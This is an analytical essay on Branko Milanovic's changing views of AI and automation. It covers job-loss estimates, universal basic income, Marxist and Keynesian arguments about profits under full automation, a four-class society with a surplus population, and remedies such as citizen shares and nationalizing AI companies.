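When he reworked the post for *Capitalism, Alone*, Milanovic added estimates of the share of jobs automation might threaten, which ranged from 7 to 47 percent in the United States and from 6 to 55 percent in Japan. The high figures come from researchers who ask experts which occupations automation is likely to affect, then count every job in those occupations. Researchers who look at the separate tasks within each occupation get much lower figures, between 6 and 12 percent for rich countries, because automation can take over some tasks, such as a bookkeeper's data entry, without eliminating the job. Neither method counts new jobs,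 as Milanovic points out, so even an accurate estimate would not show the effect on total employment.

Milanovic was also doubtful about universal basic income, which fear of mass unemployment had made popular. It is a regular cash payment to every citizen, with no conditions. People on the left like it because it raises the lowest incomes, and they would tax the rich to pay for it. People on the right hope that once everyone has a decent minimum, nobody will mind how much the rich make. Milanovic thinks at least one side is bound to be disappointed.

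One of Milanovic's four objections to a universal basic income is that hardly anyone has tried it. Mongolia paid $16.50 a month for two years, until the mineral revenue that funded the payments ran out. Iran replaced energy subsidies with $45 a month for 96 percent of its people, and Milanovic says the payments lasted one year. Finland's trial covered only 2,000 unemployed people, so it was neither universal nor unconditional.

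Cost is another problem. If a government pays for a basic income by cutting existing benefits, the payment may be too small to live on. A generous payment would require higher taxes, which basic income's supporters on the right are unlikely to accept.

His other two objections are about principle. Welfare states insure people against particular risks, such as illness, old age and losing a job, whereas a basic income pays everyone the same whatever happens to them. A basic income might also divide society. Milanovic imagines 20 percent of working-age people choosing not to work, alongside rich heirs who don't need to, while the middle class does the work, and he asks whether that would be a good society.

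He says that none of these objections defeats the idea, but that together they are a reason not to rush. That seems fair for an economy with plenty of jobs. The lack of experience is mainly an argument for bigger trials. The worry about idleness is that people who could find work would choose not to, so it is much weaker if AI has taken the jobs. He later conceded that a guaranteed income might solve the economic problem of people displaced by AI, though not the psychological one.

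### AI according to Marx and the neoclassical economists

In his spring 2026 essay, Milanovic asked whether capitalism could survive if AI did nearly all the work. He answered first in Marx's terms, then in those of neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach that explains prices and incomes by supply and demand.

Marx divided a capitalist's spending into two parts. Constant capital (*c*) buys machines, buildings and materials. Marx called it "constant" because he thought these things pass on only their own value to the product. Variable capital (*v*) pays wages. In Marx's theory, workers add more value than they get in wages, and the difference, surplus value (*s*), is the source of all profit. The ratio *c*/*v*, called the organic composition of capital, is high when a firm has a lot of machinery and few workers.

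The profit rate is surplus value divided by all the capital spent:

*s*/(*c* + *v*) = (*s*/*v*)/(*c*/*v* + 1)

Suppose surplus value equals wages. If a firm spends equal amounts on machines and wages, the profit rate is 50 percent. If it spends 9 times as much on machines as on wages, the rate is 10 percent, and at 99 times it is 1 percent. As automation becomes complete, total wages, surplus value and profit all fall to zero.

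Capitalists would still automate, because the first firm to do so can produce more cheaply than its rivals. Once all firms have automated, the advantage disappears and they employ less of the labor that produces surplus value. Milanovic credits Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman, Marxist economists of the early 20th century, with discussing how this could lead to the end of capitalism.

His neoclassical argument leads to the same result through demand. A fully automated economy pays no wages, so it is unclear who would buy what it produces. Without a huge redistribution of income to people who don't work, firms can't sell their output and profits fall to zero. This argument is closer to Keynes than to standard neoclassical theory, in which owners' income also creates demand and capital can earn a return without workers.

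Milanovic does not expect this to happen, because he thinks a second sector will develop in which people do the work. He mentions nursing, sports, top-level cooking, bartending and creative writing. AI may replace thousands of teachers, but he expects more demand for those who can teach better than it does. Some workers would lose their skills, while others, competing with machines, would become more skilled than anyone is today.

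In Marx's theory, a labor-intensive sector produces a lot of surplus value, and competition spreads it across industries. Capital leaves industries with low profits, which reduces supply and raises prices there, and enters industries with high profits, where prices fall. This continues until every industry earns the same rate of profit on its capital. The numbers below illustrate the argument, but they are not Milanovic's own, and they assume that surplus value equals wages.

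| Sector | *c* | *v* | *s* | Profit rate on its own | Profit once rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 900 | 10 | 10 | 1.1% | 152 |
| Labor-intensive | 100 | 190 | 190 | 65.5% | 48 |
| Whole economy | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 16.7% | 200 |

On its own, the automated sector would earn 10 on a capital of 910, or about 1.1 percent. With equal profit rates, both sectors earn about 16.7 percent, which is the total surplus value of 200 divided by the total capital of 1,200. The automated sector then makes a profit of 152, although its workers produce only 10 of surplus value. The other 142 comes from the labor-intensive sector through prices. If the automated sector doubled in size and the labor-intensive one stayed the same, the common rate would fall to about 10 percent. This is why Milanovic says the two must grow together.

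### Profits without wages

The Marxist half of the argument depends on the labor theory of value, which most economists reject, but it has a problem even if that theory is correct. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages stay the same, those techniques can't lower the economy's profit rate. Automation also makes machines cheaper, so a firm can have far more machines per worker without *c*/*v* rising to match. Milanovic treats "more capital-intensive" and "higher organic composition" as interchangeable, which hides this possibility.

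The demand half runs into a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, which a reader raised under the essay. Take an economy with no government or foreign trade. Its income consists of wages and profits, and its spending consists of workers' consumption, capitalists' consumption and investment. If workers spend all their wages, the two cancel out, leaving:

Profits = investment + capitalists' consumption

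Wages do not appear in the equation, so firms can make profits without paying any. If the owners in a fully automated economy spent 400 on their own consumption and 600 on new machines, firms would take in 1,000 and pay no wages, leaving a profit of 1,000 before depreciation.

Kalecki's equation shows that profits need not vanish when wages do, but it does not guarantee that owners will spend enough to sustain them. Owners might prefer to save, and may see little point in building more factories if most people can't afford the products. In *Capitalism, Alone*, Milanovic follows John Hobson in arguing that before 1914 the European rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home. Automation could therefore cause a shortage of demand, but the rich could prevent it by spending enough.

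This weakens the comfort that Milanovic offers workers. If capitalism needed a large labor-intensive sector to make profits, there would at least be a powerful interest in having one. Even then, his argument doesn't explain how the sector would arise. In his account, individual capitalists automate even though this harms them as a class, so they would be unlikely to create jobs for the good of the system. The jobs would have to come from customers who prefer human work and can pay for it. With little wage income, those customers would mostly be rich, as in the 2015 example of personal trainers.

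Milanovic doubts that people would appreciate an AI-generated ice-skater as much as a human one, even if the performance were equally beautiful. A reader objected that this preference may not last, because children who grow up with AI-made music and writing may never acquire a taste for the human kind. Milanovic agreed that nobody knows, and added that machines are now, to some extent, becoming us, whereas in 2016 he had written that robots were no different from any other machine.

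In SPE's *Interview with Branko Milanovic*, a podcast summary from Britain's Society of Professional Economists, he still warns against the lump of labor fallacy, the assumption that the number of jobs is fixed. But he worries that new technologies may arrive before workers have adjusted to the last ones, leaving the economy in permanent transition.

Suppose each wave of technology puts 4 percent of workers out of a job, they all find new work after ten years, and a new wave comes every five years. At any time, two waves of displaced workers would be unemployed, or 8 percent of the workforce. Unemployment would therefore never go away, even if Milanovic is right that every lost job is eventually replaced.

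## AI and a society of four classes

In the summer of 2026 Milanovic published *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence* on his Substack newsletter. In the essay he imagines a surplus population, his term for people who lose their jobs to AI and may never get another. The magazine Letras Libres ran a Spanish translation, *El nuevo mundo distópico-utópico de la Inteligencia Artificial*, on 3 August.

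Milanovic goes through a series of questions, leaving some of them open, rather than offering the sketch as a forecast. AI is a general-purpose technology, which means it could spread to nearly every activity, as electricity did, though he accepts that it may disappoint. Labor economists can estimate how a particular machine or a higher minimum wage affects employment, but Milanovic thinks there is no point asking them about AI, because nobody knows how widely firms will use it.

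### Output, productivity and surplus population

AI may lead to more goods and services, or only to the same amount with fewer people working. Milanovic dictated most of the essay instead of typing it, which saved some time, but he doesn't produce more essays as a result.

He is more confident that productivity, or output per unit of human labor, will rise. It would not rise only if output fell as fast as the use of labor, which he finds very unrealistic.

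The amount of work left for people depends on both answers. Suppose productivity rises by 50 percent. If output also rises by 50 percent, employers need as many hours of work as before. If output rises by only 20 percent, they need 20 percent fewer hours, since 1.2 divided by 1.5 is 0.8. That could leave a fifth of the labor force without work or put everyone on a four-day week. In *Robotize this*, Kapanadze (2026) responds to a book by Igor Lipsitz that predicts a labor market catastrophe, making the optimistic case that higher productivity lets a society consume more or work less. But employers who pay for training and insurance for each worker usually save more by cutting staff than by cutting everyone's hours.

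Milanovic assumes that some people will lose their jobs. Some will have skills that AI has made worthless, and others would need five years or more to retrain. He prefers "surplus population" to "unemployment" because these people are not between jobs in the usual sense, and some might never work in their lives. Governments would have to extend unemployment benefits from the current six or nine months to years, or bring in a guaranteed income.

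Milanovic thinks a surplus population of 15 or 20 percent of the labor force would be politically dangerous even if the state supported it. He writes that it would be "naïve" to think that giving people enough money to survive would make them happy. They would have plenty of time to plot rebellions, and ambitious politicians could exploit their discontent.

Milanovic uses the percentages to illustrate a large number and gives no evidence that trouble starts there. Unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 25 percent in 2013. New parties broke up the old party systems, but both countries remained democracies. But unlike Milanovic's surplus population, most of the unemployed there could still hope that a recovery would bring jobs back.

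### Profits and the capital share

Milanovic expects total profits to rise, since AI is a form of capital and its owners will make money from it. He expects a few of them to become rich enough to have huge political influence. One of these "techno-lords" might lead the malcontents against the others, which he compares to the fall of the Roman republic and the feuds among Russia's oligarchs after communism.

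The profit rate could still fall if companies invest in AI faster than their profits grow. In his spring essay on Marx, Milanovic argued that the rate would fall toward zero under complete automation. Here he expects it to stay roughly the same, because AI will also make a lot of older capital worthless, reducing the capital that profits are divided by. This will ruin the owners of that older capital, and Milanovic adds these former capitalists to the malcontents.

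He concludes that capital's share of national income will almost certainly rise. The reasoning uses an identity:

Capital share = profit rate × (capital ÷ national income)

These numbers are illustrative and are not Milanovic's. If a country's capital is worth 6 times its annual income and earns 5 percent a year, the owners of that capital get 30 percent of national income. If AI investment raises the ratio to 8 and the profit rate stays at 5 percent, they get 40 percent. The profit rate would have to fall to 3.75 percent to keep their share at 30 percent.

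One step in this argument is weak. Suppose national income is 100, capital is 600 and profits are 30, so the profit rate is 5 percent. If AI investment raises capital to 800 but income and profits don't change, the profit rate falls to 3.75 percent. If 200 of older capital then becomes worthless, the rate returns to 5 percent, but owners still get 30 out of 100. Writing off old capital can restore the profit rate, but it can't raise the capital share, because it lowers the ratio of capital to income by the same factor. The share rises only if total profits grow faster than national income.

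More capital has tended to lower returns and raise wages. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why with hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, while hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. Trammell and Patel expect AI to end this pattern, since machines would do the work of the hands too. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labor's share of income falls toward zero in all the standard models if automation goes far enough.

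It is harder to say how far is far enough. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, points out that such scenarios mix separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear matters a great deal for computer chips. If AI equipment worth 200 lasts five years, its owners must spend 40 a year replacing it before they gain anything.

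Milanovic is more cautious about whether a higher capital share would increase inequality. The rich own most of the capital now, but he allows that AI might also raise capital income for people in the middle of the income distribution. He does not doubt that the surplus population's benefits would be far below their old wages.

### The four classes

Milanovic calls the result a "tetra society". At the bottom is the surplus population, which he also calls "idle helots" and the lumpenproletariat, Marx's word for people outside regular work. The state would keep them quiet with a minimum benefit for life and cheap streaming entertainment around the clock, a modern version of bread and circuses.

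The next class up is a large group of service workers whose jobs AI can't do yet. Their wages are low to moderate, and they live with the threat of falling into the class below. The third class is the homoploutic one, the roughly 3 percent of Americans who are in the top tenth by both wages and capital income. The extraordinarily rich, who could number in the thousands, are at the top.

The helots are an odd comparison, because the citizens of ancient Sparta lived off the helots' farm work, while nobody would need the labor of a surplus population. That population would be in a weaker position than the helots, since it could not go on strike. Its members would still have votes, which may be why Milanovic worries more about politicians than about employers.

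He doesn't say how large the two lower classes would be or why service workers would be badly paid. In the spring he had expected some people competing with machines to become more skilled than anyone is today, and they could presumably charge for that skill. Low wages make more sense if displaced office workers compete for the remaining jobs with the people already in them, so that the second class would get poorer as the first got larger.

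The service workers are the closest this society has to a middle class, but Milanovic thinks their incomes are too low and insecure for them to count as one. He compares the society to the income pyramids of pre-industrial societies, where many people had similarly low incomes and incomes rose steeply near the top. Those societies were too poor for an elite to take very much, but that limit would hardly apply to a rich AI economy.

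This leads him to reverse what he calls a 20th-century dogma, that economic development and education create a large middle class, which keeps politics stable. He suggests this may have been true only of "Fordist" societies, those built on mass production in factories. The most advanced countries could lose their middle class and become more turbulent, while countries with less AI keep a more familiar class structure.

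But poorer countries may not be spared. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026), the economist and Australian politician Andrew Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens countries that export services, such as India and the Philippines. An Indian accountant who works for American clients could lose her job to AI even if nobody in India uses it.

### People rich in both wages and capital

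Milanovic thinks the homoploutic class might grow. Its members may own no shares in the new AI companies now, but they have the income to buy them, so they can keep their position and others can join them.

His essay with Nils Gilman, *The End Of Upward Mobility*, is less reassuring. It starts with James Burnham, an American political theorist who argued in 1941 that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. Milanovic and Gilman think Burnham was right to ask who controls the means of production and what class this creates, but that his answer was wrong because managers rose by becoming capitalists themselves. AI is about to test the class these managers formed.

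The Italian translation, Milanović and Gilman's *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), gives figures that make clearer what this class has to lose. In 2022, a homoploutic American received about $20,548 from capital, or over $80,000 for a household of four, in addition to a high salary. The family can rely on the salary if the stock market has a bad year and on its investments if someone loses a job. Milanovic and Gilman think this would have surprised Marx, because the conflict between capital and labor now exists within a single person.

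In its subtitle, Noema says that AI "is coming for the meritocracy". Internazionale, the Italian weekly that translated the essay, summarizes it as saying that for forty years the same people had the best jobs and much of the financial income, and that this arrangement is ending, one way or another. In the solo essay, by contrast, the arrangement survives and perhaps expands.

The disagreement is about salaries. Milanovic's solo argument holds only as long as lawyers, managers and software engineers keep earning enough to buy shares. If AI cuts their pay, a household of four still has its $80,000, which is comfortable but far from rich. It might do better if it owns shares in AI companies, since the technology that cut its pay would also make those shares more valuable. If AI instead makes a family's capital obsolete, the family would lose both its salary and its income from capital.

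If well-paid jobs disappear, people who don't yet own capital would be worse off, because they would lose one of the main ways into the capital-owning class. Those who already own capital would keep it.

### Three remedies

In his essay of 14 September 2026, Milanovic lists three things governments could do about a rising capital share and a surplus population. The first is a guaranteed minimum income for people displaced by AI. He thinks this may still leave psychological and social problems.

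There would probably be enough money to support people without work. In the illustration where owners' share rises from 30 to 40 percent of national income, suppose a fifth of the labor force is jobless and the other four-fifths earn the remaining 60 percent in wages. Paying every jobless person half the average wage would cost 7.5 percent of national income, or three-quarters of what the owners gained. However, someone would have to collect that money from the owners every year, and they would have the means and motive to resist.

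His second proposal is to give every citizen shares in the top AI companies, which they could not resell, so that inequality need not rise when capital's share of income does. The ban on resale is sensible, because many Russians sold their privatization vouchers cheaply in the 1990s and the buyers ended up owning the companies. But a share that nobody can sell is worth only the dividends it pays, and fast-growing companies often pay none. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, also wants reforms to spread share ownership in response to AI, according to 第一财经日报's *前世行首席经济学家：AI时代，如何避免失业与财富集中？* (2026).

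The third is to nationalize AI companies, put their profits in a sovereign fund and pay the proceeds to all citizens. Milanovic says this would distribute income much as the citizens' shares would. Nationalization would also give the state control of the companies, whereas no outside body would control them under the share plan. He wants state control mainly for reasons unrelated to income. He doesn't discuss whether governments would be more careful than companies, though a government that thinks it is in a race with another country has its own reasons to hurry.

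A reader of the sketch suggested that governments pay for more labor-intensive public services, such as education, health care and the arts. This would give people work as well as money, so it answers Milanovic's worry about idleness better than any of his own proposals.

All three remedies are for citizens of the country that has the AI companies. The Indian accountant who lost her American clients would get no guaranteed income from Washington and no shares. This gap is surprising because Milanovic has spent much of his career showing how much people's incomes depend on their citizenship.

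### Founders' ideology and the risk of extinction

Milanovic's case for state control depends partly on the beliefs of the people who now run the companies. He recommends Nicholas Mulder's essay *Reading Max Weber in the Age of AI* and Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff's book *Muskism*, which examine what Silicon Valley's leaders believe. He sees these beliefs as a mixture of millennialism, eugenics, the search for utopia and the wish to spread humanity beyond Earth. He thinks they matter more than Edison's or Ford's beliefs did, because AI founders expect to change what it means to be human, not just replace some labor.

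Milanovic also thinks many Silicon Valley leaders would like to take decisions away from voters. Governments had already handed some decisions to bodies of experts during the decades of globalization. In his account, these leaders would go much further and let technology make political decisions, because they believe that what works in a centrally run company should work for a society. He describes this as a general outlook and quotes none of them, so it is hard to tell how many hold it.

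Milanovic says very little about whether AI might kill everyone. He mentions the alarm raised by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Lowenstein's comparison of humans with horses, then drops the subject "since I do not have enough knowledge".

He had already used the same fear a few paragraphs earlier. AI researchers say that competition is so intense, and the possible profits so large, that nobody has the time or the interest to consider catastrophic consequences. The more one believes this, Milanovic argues, the stronger the case for nationalization. He can consistently argue this without judging the risk himself, just as someone who knows no engineering can want inspectors at a nuclear plant. But the inspectors have to know some engineering, and he doesn't say where the state would find people who understand AI better than the companies do.

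### Whether new work absorbs the displaced

In 2016 Milanovic was confident that new jobs would replace the old ones, as they had for two centuries. The four-class sketch includes a large group for whom this doesn't happen. In September he wrote that AI is so far mostly substituting for workers, including programmers, translators, legal assistants, taxi drivers and teachers, though it may raise the wages of others.

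The employment data are less clear than his list makes them seem. According to Leigh, there are hints in US payroll records that employers have slowed their hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, but studies from Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is responsible. Young workers could be having trouble for other reasons, and a slowdown in hiring is far short of a surplus population of 15 percent. The results may also soon be out of date, because they describe what employers did with earlier, weaker AI.

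Studies of people who use AI at work, however, suggest that it can make workers more equal. Leigh describes research on more than 5,000 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by 15 percent with an AI assistant. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 percent, and those with two months' experience did as well as others with six. In a randomized experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. But workers could still lose their jobs. If the number of customers stays the same, a firm whose agents are 15 percent more productive needs 13 percent fewer of them.

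Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, told Wong that the likely default is for AI to replace many people who do routine tasks, including white-collar workers at the start of their careers (*Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*, 2026). He added that it is too early to be sure.

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), Milanovic's colleague Krugman argues instead that AI probably won't cause mass unemployment but will slow wage growth, and might even make real wages fall. He reasons that spending on data centers is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing investment, and that data centers employ very few people for the money they cost. Demand for labor is therefore lower than it would have been, even if AI replaces no one.

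Krugman and Milanovic could both be right about the capital share and still describe different societies. If wages fall from 70 to 60 percent of national income, one worker in seven might have no job while the rest earn as much as before. Or everyone might keep their job and earn a seventh less than they otherwise would. Only the first case would produce Milanovic's bottom class. Acento's *¿La IA podrá crear una 'clase baja permanente'?*, a Spanish version of a *Financial Times* article, takes the middle position that talk of a permanent underclass may be exaggerated but AI could still split the labor market into two tiers.

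Total wages can also grow while labor's share of income falls. *Anthropic imaginó tres economías posibles para 2030* (Parolari, 2026) describes three possible US economies that Anthropic modeled for 2030. In the most extreme, GDP grows by 32.4 percent. If labor's share fell from 70 to 60 percent in such an economy, total wages would still rise by about 13 percent. Not everyone's pay would rise, though, because pay for knowledge work falls by more than 10 percent in Anthropic's scenario.

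### Who owns the capital

Milanovic has also changed how he treats ownership. In 2016 he denied that there were any "owners of robots", but now they are the top class in the society he describes. The evidence supports him better here than it does on jobs. Krugman (2026) reports in *The New Inequality* that wages are a declining share of US national income and corporate profits a rising one. Labor's share was already falling before the AI boom, so AI can't be the original cause, though Krugman expects AI to speed up the fall.

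About 60 percent of American households have negligible income from capital, according to Milanović and Gilman, while the richest 1 percent of capital owners received nearly $100,000 per person in 2022. Because ownership is so concentrated, AI looks unlikely to raise capital income in the middle of the distribution, as Milanovic suggests it could, unless governments change who owns the capital. Leigh adds that if a handful of companies own the leading AI models, they could charge the rest of the economy for access, like the owners of toll roads.

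### A change without an explanation

Milanovic doesn't seem to have explained why he changed his emphasis. Neither the sketch nor the list of his AI writings in his September essay mentions his robots post. In the list, he describes the sketch as being about a dystopian society "some people fear", which makes the fear sound like someone else's. In the same essay, he still treats AI, for economic purposes, like any other labor-saving technology.

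The two positions are closer than they look. In 2016 he accepted that machines destroy jobs in the short run, and five years of retraining could still count as the short run. What he says about people who never work again is harder to reconcile with his earlier position. He now argues that nobody can predict the effects of a general-purpose technology, but electricity was also one, and it was among the two centuries of inventions that had made him confident about jobs.

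Ricardo was more open about changing his mind on machinery. He admitted in the 1821 edition of his *Principles* that his views "had undergone a considerable change", as Krugman (2026) recalls in *Technology, Capital and Skills*.
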